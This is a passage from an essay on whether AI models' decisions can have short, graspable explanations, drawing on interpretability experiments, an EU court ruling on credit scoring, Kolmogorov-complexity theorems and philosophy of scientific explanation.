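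A much larger set of experiments points to the opposite danger. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants saw either its inner workings or a black box. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

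As expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, making it the most simulatable version in Lipton's terms. But they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect this was due to information overload.

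The results are compatible, because the experiments measured different things. The music study tested people's knowledge of how a system works, which increases when they get more information. Catching a bad price estimate requires attention to one unusual apartment, and showing people the model's weights may well distract them from it. Both studies used simple systems and fairly short tasks, so they are weak evidence about a researcher who spends months on one network. They do show that simulatability is not enough for the practical benefits people hope to get from understanding.

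### Does a formula count as an explanation in law?

European judges have had to decide what someone affected by an automated decision must be able to grasp. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The EU's data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

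The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant with an income of 40 gets this kind of explanation when told that the application would have passed with a debt of 30.

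Besides being short and clear, an explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The Austrian court saw clear signs that CK had received something else. Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it had weighted certain data equally, although the real assessment had led to her being turned down. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the two results differed, the firm had to explain why.

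The ruling also allows one person to read the explanation while another checks it. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. CK might then get a few sentences, while a judge has the formula and can check them against it.

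## What the mathematics of compression proves

According to premise 3, a graspable account gets some of the model's behaviour wrong because it is so much smaller than the model. Two recent papers try to prove something close to this. The proofs require a measure of size that doesn't depend on how the model is stored, since a large file can contain very little information. For example, a file with the letters "ab" repeated a million times takes up two megabytes, but one line of code can produce it.

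### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. The complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$, such as a trained model, is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as $f$ for every input. Changing the programming language changes $K(f)$ by at most a fixed amount, because a program can start with a translator from one language to the other.

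Most long strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so there aren't enough shorter programs for every string to have one. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

An upper limit on a model's complexity is easy to find. Kimi K3's complexity can't be greater than the size of its weights plus the code that runs them. A lower limit is much harder to find. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and nobody can use a given system of axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity is above a certain level, which is fixed for that system. So it may be impossible to prove that a given model is as complex as it looks.

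The measure also ignores how long the program takes to run. Suppose a network learns the game of Go purely by playing against itself. The rules of Go, the training code and the starting number for the random choices are together enough to recreate every weight. The network's complexity is therefore at most the length of that training program, which could be far smaller than the weights. But reading the training program would not tell anyone why the network made a particular move. (For a language model, the recipe would have to include the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.)

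### A simpler function must differ somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model $f$ as another function $g$ that approximates it and that people can interpret. The explanation error function gives the smallest error that any function of complexity $k$ or less can achieve:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g)\,\le\, k} \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

The error $\mathcal{E}$ can be either the worst error on any input or the average error, weighted by how often each input occurs.

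Rao's central theorem is that any $g$ significantly simpler than $f$ gives a different output for at least one input. To prove this, suppose $g$ is simpler than $f$ but agrees with it on every input. Then $g$ and $f$ are the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ also computes $f$. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for $f$, which is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. A single different output is enough to satisfy it, even on an input that nobody will ever use. Rao also derives a minimum for the worst error, equal to the smallest possible change in one output. This minimum is one wrong answer for a model that answers yes or no, but zero for a model whose score can be any real number, because such a score has no smallest change.

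Rao nevertheless concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The proof assumes that the minimum error grows with the gap in complexity between the model and the explanation, but the minimum Rao derived doesn't depend on that gap. A weaker conclusion still holds. Some possible models have no short and accurate account, so a regulator can't demand one for every model that anyone could build, though a particular complex model may still have one.

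### Parity and a random table

An invented function shows how little the theorem implies about a limited range of inputs. It takes whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,999:

$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ if } n \text{ is even, } 1 \text{ if } n \text{ is odd} & \text{for } n < 1{,}000 \\ \text{entry } n - 1{,}000 \text{ of a table of a million random bits} & \text{for } n \ge 1{,}000 \end{cases}$$

Because of the table, the complexity of $f$ is almost certainly about a million bits. The account "parity" gives 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd number. It is a tiny program, so by Rao's theorem it must differ from $f$ somewhere. It differs for about half of the numbers from 1,000 up, but it is correct for every number below 1,000. Someone who wants to know why $f(7)$ is 1 can learn the whole reason from it, because the table plays no part in that answer.

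The same example is a problem for Rao's lemma that every function simpler than $f$ has an average error above zero, even if some inputs never occur. If numbers from 1,000 up never occur, the average error of "parity" is zero, although it is far simpler than $f$.

The mistake is in how Rao's proof handles inputs that never occur. Rao replaces $f$ on those inputs with something simple, which gives a simpler function $f'$. In the example, $f'$ could be parity everywhere. Rao then argues that a program for $f'$, plus corrections for the replaced outputs, would describe $f$ in fewer than $K(f)$ bits, a contradiction. But in the example the corrections are the whole table, which takes a million bits, so the combined description is no shorter than $K(f)$ and there is no contradiction.

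The lemma holds for a finite set of inputs if each has some chance of occurring, but the average error can still be negligible. If one input in a million comes from the table, "parity" is wrong about once in two million uses.

Similarly, most possible inputs to a language model such as Kimi K3 are gibberish that no one will ever type, yet the model's exact response to each of them counts towards its complexity. An account could be wrong about nearly all of these inputs and still be right about everything people actually ask. This does little to reassure an engineer worried about attackers, because they may choose strange inputs on purpose.

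### How wrong a short account has to be

For the inputs in the table, premise 3 is true and the errors are large. Rao proves a version of this for random yes-or-no functions by counting. The chance that a given account matches at least three quarters of $N$ random bits is at most $e^{-N/8}$, or about $2^{-0.18N}$. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ accounts of up to $k$ bits, so if $k$ is below about $0.18N$, it is very unlikely that any of them matches that well.

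Rao states the result for accounts almost as long as the full table, which is too strong. An account that consisted of the first 60% of the table and 0s for the rest would be wrong for only about 20% of the entries. But the proof works for short accounts, the ones that matter here. For the table of a million bits, almost certainly every account shorter than about 22 kilobytes is wrong for at least a quarter of the entries. The same kind of count shows that a one-kilobyte paragraph, the size Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind, could match at most about 55% of the entries, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

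However, complexity alone doesn't determine the size of the error. Suppose another function has a billion possible inputs and gives 0 for all of them except the last million, where it uses the same random table. Its complexity is still about a million bits, but the account "always 0" is wrong for only about 0.05% of the inputs. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* proves more generally that, for strings of bits, the curve relating the length of a description to the smallest error possible at that length can have almost any shape within certain limits.

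In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) give a similar result for models that output probabilities. They start with a simple set of probabilities and shift a tiny amount of probability onto one extremely complex output. The new set is at least roughly as complex as that output, because anyone with a program for the new set could find the output by checking where the two sets differ. Yet a model that keeps using the simple set performs almost as well as possible. Suzuki and Wang offer this as a reason not to measure the complexity of a task this way. It is also a good reason not to infer a large error from a large difference in complexity.

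Trained models probably lie somewhere between parity and the table. A network that can close strings in Python code has learned a rule, but a language model that can give thousands of people's dates of birth has stored something much more like a table, and no short account could reproduce all the dates. Nobody knows how much of a large model consists of rules and how much is closer to a table.

### Smooth functions with many inputs

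The outputs of many models change gradually with their inputs, so one statement can cover many similar inputs. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. In the loan network, for example, an extra thousand dollars of debt never lowers the score by more than 1.

Rao shows how to approximate any such function with $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. The method is to divide the space of inputs into equal boxes and record one output for each box. Suppose $L$ is 1, the tolerated error is 0.05, and distance means the largest change in any single input. Ten divisions per input are then enough, which makes 100 boxes for two inputs and $10^{20}$ for twenty. In general, the length $\kappa_f(\delta)$ of the shortest account with an error of at most $\delta$ satisfies:

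$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d} \log \frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

Rao takes this as an explanation of why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the formula is only an upper limit on how long an account must be, and an account may be much shorter. A function that always gives 0.5 is Lipschitz for any number of inputs, and its complete account is a few words long. This function is also a counterexample to the lower limit that Rao gives for all Lipschitz functions. In proving that limit, Rao confuses the most that $f$ could vary within a region with the amount it actually varies.

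A correct lower limit on description length has to be about the hardest functions in the class, and *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (Vozmishchev, 2026) proves one. For a single input, Vozmishchev divides the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal cells and chooses, for each cell, whether to add a bump or leave it flat, which gives $2^n$ different functions. The bumps are more than twice as high as the tolerated error, so no account can be within that error of two of the functions. Each function therefore needs its own description, and since there are fewer than $2^n$ descriptions shorter than $n$ bits, at least one function needs $n$ bits or more.

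The limit on slope determines how many bumps fit. With $L = 1$ and a tolerated error of 0.01, 24 fit. With ten inputs, the same construction has $24^{10}$ cells, so the hardest function needs about $6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, or 8 terabytes, in any language. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) derives the same exponential growth differently, from the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the class of functions.

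Some smooth functions have no short description, even an approximate one. The hardest ones with thousands of inputs would take more bits to describe than any computer could store. A trained network must be far simpler than these, because its weights describe it completely and fit on a set of disks. The theorem doesn't establish how much simpler it is.

The inputs that occur may also vary in far fewer ways than the count of numbers in each input suggests. Rao shows that the exponent in the upper limit then falls from $d$ to the dimension of the set of inputs that occur, at least for Lipschitz functions and average error. In Rao's example, each input consists of 1,000 numbers but lies close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. The upper limit guarantees that an account of that length exists. But the limit is still high, because dividing each of the ten dimensions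 into ten parts would produce ten billion boxes.

### Accounts of a neighbourhood

An account may need to be right only near one input, such as one applicant's case. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best account of a neighbourhood is at least as accurate as the best account of the whole model, because the account of the whole model can also be used for the neighbourhood.

Rao's stronger claim is that the length of a local account grows only with the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$, where $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof works if $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, because the output then barely changes and a single number describes it well enough. For a larger neighbourhood, Rao imagines a program that finds the small region containing the input and returns the number for that region, but Rao doesn't count the bits needed to store the numbers. If the neighbourhood grew to include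 every possible input, the claim would contradict Vozmishchev's lower limit.

The case that Rao does prove is not very useful to an applicant. Near an income of 40 and a debt of 35, the loan network's score falls by 1 for each extra thousand dollars of debt and rises by 0.5 for each extra thousand of income. So "the score is within 1.5 of −5" is correct for everyone whose income and debt are each within a thousand dollars of these values. This description is short and accurate, but an applicant can't learn from it what would have led to a loan.

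The rule that compares debt with half of income is only slightly longer, but it is exact even for someone who earns ten times as much as this applicant, because the unit $a_2$ is zero for both people. Distance from the applicant is therefore a poor guide to whether a short account will hold for another person. This matters for local surrogate models, which developers usually fit to inputs close to the one in question.

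### The complexity of a single output

Suzuki and Wang study a different quantity, the complexity of one output given its input. They allow a separate explanation for each input, so their result also applies to accounts of single decisions. Their model gives a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$ for an input $x$. In slightly simplified notation, they prove that:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e_X) + 2\log(\ell(e_X)+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

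Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is a correct output for it, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the cases the model faces. The terms are as follows:

- $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$ is the log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct output. It is 0 if the model gives that output a probability of 1, and 3 bits if the probability is 1/8.
- $\ell(e_X)$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation for the input $X$. This means a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output to any precision.
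- $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the output when it receives the input.
- $c$ is a constant that is the same for every model. It is negative, to allow for the length of the programs that read the explanation and decode the output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation knows the probability of every output, so they can use a code that gives likely outputs short labels. The label for $y$ is about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits long. The explanation and the label are enough to reconstruct $y$, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $y$.

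If correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanations must be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a "quadrilemma" because a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can interpret and complete faithfulness can't all occur together. The only fact about interpretability they use is that an interpretable explanation has to be short. A long but regular explanation doesn't avoid the problem, because a regular text has a short equivalent.

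The inequality implies almost nothing about a yes-or-no classifier. The only outputs are "yes" and "no", and a program that prints either is only a few bits long, so $C(Y \mid X)$ is tiny for every applicant, however complicated the bank's model is. Even an empty explanation would satisfy the inequality. The same is true of the function with the random table, since each of its outputs is a single bit. Getting a useful limit would require treating a long list of inputs as one input and the list of answers as one output. If the list covered the whole random table, the output would have a complexity of about a million bits, and a complete explanation would have to be about that long.

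Long texts and images can be complex enough for the inequality to matter, but whether it does depends on why they are complex. For example, a typical sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A good model asked for such a sequence gives every possible sequence the same probability, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits and the explanation doesn't need to supply any more information. This makes sense because "each toss is heads or tails with equal probability" is a complete explanation of the model's behaviour.

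Suppose someone asks the model to recite a particular chapter of a novel, and it does so perfectly. The log-perplexity is close to zero because only one output is correct. If the chapter has 20,000 characters and compresses to two bits per character, the output still has a complexity of about 40,000 bits. Apart from the constant, a completely faithful explanation would have to be that long, because it would have to contain the chapter.

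Images work the same way. A request for a photograph of a cat has a vast number of good answers, and most of the detail in each is unpredictable, so log-perplexity accounts for most of the complexity. A request for an exact copy of a famous painting, however, has only one good answer. Suzuki and Wang prove that the complexity of correct outputs can exceed their unpredictability by any amount, using a case where one complex string is always the right answer, but they can't measure how large the difference is for real tasks. Their belief that no short program could do what large language models do is a hypothesis, based on how poorly computers wrote before such models existed.

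The constant $c$ may also matter more than it seems, because it depends partly on the length of the program that turns an explanation into probabilities. This program can be small if the explanation is in a formal language. For an explanation in ordinary English, the program would have to interpret English and contain much of a human reader's knowledge, so it could well be gigabytes long. The constant would then be larger than the complexity of any single text or image that people normally ask for, and the inequality would set no limit on the explanation.

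### Reproducing a model and explaining it

Both papers define an explanation as something that must reproduce the model's behaviour. Rao defines it as a function that gives an output for every input. Suzuki and Wang require a completely faithful explanation to give the probability of every output. They accept that an open model's code and published weights are a complete explanation in this sense, although nobody could read them all. They add that if researchers count a model's activations as part of its output, the inequality also applies to accounts that must reproduce those activations.

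The theorems therefore support premise 3 for accounts that give an output for every input and are simpler than the model. Such an account must be wrong on some inputs, though perhaps only on ones that never occur. The theorems don't apply to "The debt was too high, and at 30 or less the model would have approved the loan", because this statement leaves the outcome for other applicants open and so can't be wrong about them. Likewise, the million random bits in the table are no reason to doubt a statement that is explicitly about numbers below 1,000.

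Neither paper argues for premise 4, the separate claim that what an account loses is part of what makes it an explanation. A complete explanation of the recited chapter would have to include every word. But someone who asks why the model produced those words may only want to know that the model had memorised the chapter and was prompted to recite it.

Both papers advise settling for less than a full explanation. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that are important for its use. Rao argues that rules demanding "full explainability" are impossible to satisfy unless they state an acceptable error. Rao would have regulators specify, for each purpose, which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what form the explanation may take. The EU court's ruling on CK's credit assessment already requires less than a reproduction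 of the model.

Following this advice requires knowing which parts matter, and Kolmogorov complexity does not identify them. The table accounts for nearly all the complexity of $f$ but is irrelevant to why $f(7)$ is 1.

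## Whether an explanation needs more than what made the difference

According to premise 4, a short account loses part of what makes an account an explanation. Many philosophers of science think that losing detail often makes an explanation better. In their view, an explanation should mention whatever made a difference to the outcome and leave out the rest. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) gives the usual reason, which is that abstraction filters out details irrelevant to the explanation.

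The best-known example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A square peg with sides of 1 inch won't go through a round hole that is 1 inch across. Someone could explain this by listing the position of every molecule in the peg and the board, then calculating that no possible movement gets the peg through. Or they could point out that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought the second explanation was clearly better. It applies equally to steel and oak pegs, whereas the molecular calculation for a steel peg wouldn't show whether an oak one would fit.

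The example shows that some details are dispensable. Applying the idea to a model's decision requires a way to tell which ones.

### Removing what the outcome doesn't need

The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a procedure for finding what made the difference to an outcome. It starts with a full and correct causal story from which the outcome follows, then removes each factor, or replaces it with a less specific statement, as long as the outcome still follows. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) describes the result as the least detailed causal story that still makes the outcome certain or at least highly probable. This story leaves out details that affect only how the outcome happens, not whether it happens.

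The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a shattered window. A full physical account would cover everything that determined the shape of every shard. To explain only why the window broke, we can leave out nearly all of that detail and say roughly that something hard hit the glass with enough force.

The procedure also works on the loan network. The full story contains the applicant's income of 40 and debt of 35, the rules for both units and the formula for the score. The debt doesn't have to be exactly 35, since anything above 30 would have led to a refusal, and the income doesn't have to be exactly 40. One statement can replace both figures, that the debt was more than 10 plus half the income. The second unit can be left out, because it can only lower the score, which the first unit has already pushed below zero.

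The remaining explanation is that the bank refuses anyone whose debt is more than 10 plus half their income, and this applicant's debt was above that limit. Unlike the earlier rule about *exactly* when the network refuses, this one has no exceptions, because it doesn't cover applicants with smaller debts. So the explanation leaves out the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott, but it contains nothing false.

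Further loosening could produce the statement "either the debt was too high or the income was too low." This also describes a sufficient reason for refusal and is even less specific, but it is hardly a better explanation for this applicant. Strevens rules out such statements by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways of making the statement true must be similar causal processes in terms of fundamental physics. For example, a rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but they do so through different processes, so "a rock or a sonic boom" doesn't explain why a particular window broke.

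Critics find this requirement vague, and it may exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists use the same equations for many kinds of predator and prey, although lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. Strevens replies that such explanations treat part of the system as a black box, and that describing what is inside would deepen them. Physical similarity is also an odd standard for a neural network, since the same weights can run on quite different hardware. A natural substitute is to count two refusals as similar if the same units produced them. In the loan network, this separates refusals for high debt from refusals for low income.

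### What would have happened otherwise

On James Woodward's account, an explanation must let us answer some questions about the outcome of the form "what if things had been different?", and it is deeper if it lets us answer more of them. The answers depend on what would happen under an intervention, meaning a change to one variable alone. For example, if a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant, the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either.

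Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. The card's scarlet colour caused the pecking, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue card. But someone who hears only this doesn't learn that the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon card. Woodward therefore considers the claim about scarlet true but incomplete. The more specific description of the cause gives less information about what the pecking depends on.

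Woodward also explains when an explanation may leave out fine detail. Let $X$ be a coarse variable, $Y$ a set of finer ones and $E$ the outcome. $Y$ is conditionally irrelevant to $E$ given $X$ if both $X$ and $Y$ make a difference to $E$, but no intervention on $Y$ that leaves $X$ unchanged affects $E$. For example, the motions of individual molecules affect the pressure of a gas, but once its temperature, volume and amount are fixed, almost any rearrangement of the molecules leaves the pressure the same.

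In the loan network, the coarse variable is the debt minus half the income. Applicants with incomes of 40, 60 and 100 and debts of 35, 45 and 65 all have a value of 15 and score −5. Given that value, their incomes and debts make no further difference to the score. This no longer holds for incomes below 20. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25 has a value of 5 and gets the loan, but one with an income of 12 and a debt of 11 has the same value and scores −19.

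Woodward accepts that conditional irrelevance may hold only for almost all values, or only within a certain range. Scientists still use the coarse variable to explain things in those cases. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to cases where fixing the coarse variable makes only some of the finer details irrelevant.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's account can't show why coarse explanations are ever better. A physicist's complete description of a system would answer every question that a coarse description answers, and many more. If explanations are deeper when they answer more questions, we should always prefer the most detailed one.

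Woodward replies that an explanation has to make its answers explicit. In the 1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that in principle implies it. A researcher with the weights of Kimi K3 is better off than Feynman was, because they can change an input, run the model and see what happens. But each run gives them the answer to only one question, and a long list of such answers may not reveal any pattern.

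Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than a detailed one that someone could actually write out. That is enough to count against premise 4, because if an explanation is no worse without certain details, those details weren't part of what made it an explanation.

### The case for more detail

Other philosophers think that detail always helps. Peter Railton introduced the idea of an ideal explanatory text, which contains everything relevant to why an event happened. Nobody could write such a text, but the explanations people give still explain the event because they convey information about part of the text.

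Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, goes further and holds that the ideal text should contain every true sentence. Bradley handles examples like Putnam's by dividing an explanation into a base, which gives the facts of the case, and a link, which is an if-then statement connecting those facts to the outcome. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anyone else's cough would have been just as annoying. "If anyone coughs, the conductor gets annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor gets annoyed", because it covers more cases. Leaving Bob out of the link therefore adds information, but leaving him out of the base loses some. The best explanation is that Bob coughed, and that the conductor gets annoyed if anyone coughs.

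The same method gives the loan applicant a good answer: "Your income is 40 and your debt is 35, and the bank refuses anyone whose debt is more than 10 plus half their income." Strevens's procedure would give this answer without the exact figures, and adding them back doesn't make the answer worse.

Bradley's view has an awkward consequence, which Bradley accepts. If Socrates held the cup of hemlock in his left hand, mentioning this improves the explanation of his death. Bradley imagines someone who believes that a god called Dexter saves anyone who drinks hemlock with their right hand. That person would need to know about the hand to understand why Socrates died. But this seems to be because of their false belief, and for anyone else the hand explains nothing.

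Elliott Sober also defends detail, arguing that the worst one can say of a lower-level explanation is that it explains too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drawback of detail that Sober's argument does not address. Each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most, so researchers who named a single carcinogen would leave out many of the cases that smoking explains.

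Even if Railton and Bradley are right that a short account is a worse explanation than a long one, premise 4 doesn't follow, because the argument against graspable accounts requires that a short account be no explanation at all. If anything, Railton's standard is too easy to meet. A bank could meet it by giving the applicant one true fragment of the ideal text, that an income of 50 would have been enough, without mentioning that paying off some of the debt would also have worked.

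### Which details are relevant

Carl Craver and David Kaplan belong to the new mechanists, a group of philosophers who hold that scientists explain how a system works by describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Critics have taken them to believe that more detail is always better. Craver had criticised Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's famous model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without describing the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them.

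Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that only relevant details count. Siegel and Craver restate this position in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2023). They say a scientific model has to reveal something about a mechanism's inner workings to explain how it works. The model doesn't have to describe all of them, and describing more doesn't automatically make it more explanatory.

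Siegel and Craver also distinguish explaining an event from explaining the law it follows, which are easy to confuse. If Anna's balloon pops because she heated it with a hair dryer, the gas law is enough to explain why, since it relates the volume of a gas to its temperature. But an explanation of why gases obey that law has to mention molecules. Just repeating the law would be like the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

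Kästner and Crook discuss an example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, and the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. The label explains this mistake, but not why CLIP relies on labels instead of the objects themselves. To explain that, researchers had to look inside the network, where they found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. Someone who knows only about the label doesn't fully understand CLIP, but can still correctly explain why it got this apple wrong.

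It is difficult to draw a line between relevant and irrelevant detail. Tiny differences at the level of quantum mechanics affect some feature of almost everything, so a detail can't count as relevant just because it makes some difference. One solution is to state more exactly what needs explaining. Craver and Kaplan do this by treating it as a contrast between two outcomes.

### Refused rather than approved

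The idea that explanations depend on contrasts is closely associated with Bas van Fraassen's 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. In his theory, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. Context usually supplies the alternatives, so two people can use the same words to ask different questions.

Three questions about the loan applicant show how much depends on this:

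- **Why did the bank refuse the loan rather than approve it?** The debt was above 30. Its exact size is irrelevant.
- **Why was the score −5 rather than −4?** The debt was 35 rather than 34. The exact size is now the whole answer.
- **Why did the bank refuse this applicant but approve someone with an income of 100 and the same debt?** This applicant's income was lower. The debt is the same in both cases, so it can't account for the difference.

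An account that includes only the fact that the debt was above 30 is enough to answer the first question but not the second.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen set no limits on what counts as relevant, so almost anything could explain anything in a suitable context. Woodward's interventions supply a limit. The applicant can choose the contrast, but the network determines whether reducing the debt from 35 to 30 would have changed the decision.

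Bradley points out that choosing a contrast doesn't settle how much detail to include. It would be wrong to explain the pigeon's pecking by the card being scarlet rather than maroon, since the pigeon would have pecked either way. But the mistake is in the choice of maroon, because "scarlet rather than blue" is equally detailed and gets the difference right. Some contrasts also don't allow a short answer. "Why did the language model write 'she' rather than 'he' here?" may have a simple answer, but someone who asks why it wrote this particular page rather than any other possible page is asking about every word at once.

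### The parity of 20 bits

In each example so far, only a few factors made the difference. Suppose instead that a device reads 20 bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, changing any one bit changes the output. All 20 bits are therefore difference-makers, even though one sentence describes the device's behaviour completely.

Strevens's procedure gets this right only because it allows details to be made less specific as well as removed. No bit's value can be removed from the explanation, because the output depends on it even when the other 19 are known. But all 20 values can be replaced with the statement that an odd number of the bits were 1, from which the output still follows.

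In Woodward's terms, the individual bits are conditionally irrelevant given the parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). Each bit matters by itself, but none matters further once the parity is fixed. For example, changing any two bits leaves the parity and the output unchanged. Ranking the bits by importance would be useless here, since all 20 are equally important.

A question about a narrower contrast can still have a narrower answer. If the device gave 0 a moment ago and gives 1 now, and only the seventh bit has changed, then that explains why the output changed.

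The sentence about parity doesn't reveal how the device works. One device might start with a 0 and switch between 0 and 1 each time it reads a 1. Another might look up the answer in a table with a million cells, one for every possible input. We can use the sentence to correctly answer what-if questions about the output of both devices. By Siegel and Craver's standard, it could explain why either device gave a particular 1, but not how either computes parity. Strevens's cohesion requirement may also apply differently to the two devices, because all odd inputs go through the same process in the switching device, while each input leads to its own cell in the other.

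### A table without a pattern

Suppose someone refills the million cells of the second device by tossing a coin for each. Like the earlier table of random bits, this one almost certainly has no short account. But fewer input bits make a difference than in the parity device. Changing one bit leads to a different cell, which has the opposite value only half the time, so on average about 10 of the 20 bits make a difference to a given output.

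Strevens's procedure gives a strange result here. Suppose the output is 1. Dropping one bit from the explanation leaves two possible cells, and both must contain a 1 for the output still to follow. Dropping three bits requires a 1 in all eight possible cells, and dropping four requires a 1 in all sixteen. Usually three bits can be dropped, but in at least 85% of cases no set of four can. The explanation is then a list of 17 bit values that applies to just eight of the million inputs.

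A less specific statement doesn't help either. The least specific statement that still implies the output is that the input was one of those for which the table contains a 1. This is true of about half a million inputs, but like the dormitive virtue, it only restates the output. In the parity device, the inputs that produce a 1 also share another property, an odd number of 1s, which a person can check without using the device. The short account depends on this second description, and counting difference-makers doesn't show whether such a description exists.

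A single output of the random table still has a short but limited explanation. The output is 1 because the cell for this input contains a 1, and it would have been 0 if the cell had contained a 0. A coin toss determined the cell's value.

A table can have almost no difference-makers and still have no short account. Suppose a random 1% of the cells contain a 1 and the rest contain a 0. For about four in five of the inputs that produce a 0, no single-bit change would alter the output. Yet a complete description of the table takes about 85,000 bits.

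| Device | Bits that would each change a typical output | Length of a complete account |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first bit | 1 | one sentence |
| Parity | 20 | one sentence |
| Random table | about 10 | about a million bits |
| Random table with 1% ones | usually none | about 85,000 bits |

The number of factors that made a difference to a model's decision therefore doesn't determine how short its explanation can be. A critic can't show that the decision has no short explanation just by showing that many factors affected it.

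### Thousands of small influences

The most serious objection to explaining a decision by what made the difference is that a network's decision may rest on thousands of small influences, with no small group of them dominating. Suppose a bank's model adds up 10,000 factors, each worth +1 or −1, and refuses the loan if the total is below zero. For one applicant, 5,100 factors count against the loan and 4,900 count in favour, so the score is −200.

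No single factor made the difference, because reversing any one negative factor would only have raised the score to −198. Reversing any 100 of the 5,100 negative factors would have been enough for a loan, but there are more than $10^{200}$ ways to choose those 100. Each philosopher's view implies a different explanation of the refusal.

If Strevens's procedure only removed factors, it would leave 5,001 of the negative ones, just enough to outweigh everything else. Any 5,001 would do, so the list would be very long and arbitrary. Loosening gives a much better explanation, which is that more than half of the factors counted against the applicant. But this works only because the factors have equal weight. If they had thousands of different weights, the loosest statement would be that the weighted total was below zero, which nearly repeats that the bank refused.

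Woodward's account has a similar difficulty. Given the score, all 10,000 factors are conditionally irrelevant to the decision, but this is true of the final score in any such model, so it isn't an important finding. "The score was −200" lets us answer very few what-if questions, because it leaves out everything the score depends on. An explanation that included some of those things would be deeper by Woodward's standard.

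The pressure of a gas also results from a vast number of tiny influences, and physicists explain it without listing them. They can use temperature instead because they can measure and change it without first knowing the pressure, and because it helps explain many other things. People could explain a network's decision in the same way if a few variables inside the network summed up thousands of small influences and could be described without referring to the decision.

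There may be no such variables. Leo Kadanoff and Goldenfeld, one of the physicists who looked for block rules in cellular automata, called it "model chaos" when every microscopic detail matters to large-scale behaviour. Woodward accepts that it may then be impossible to give an explanation, however much people want one.

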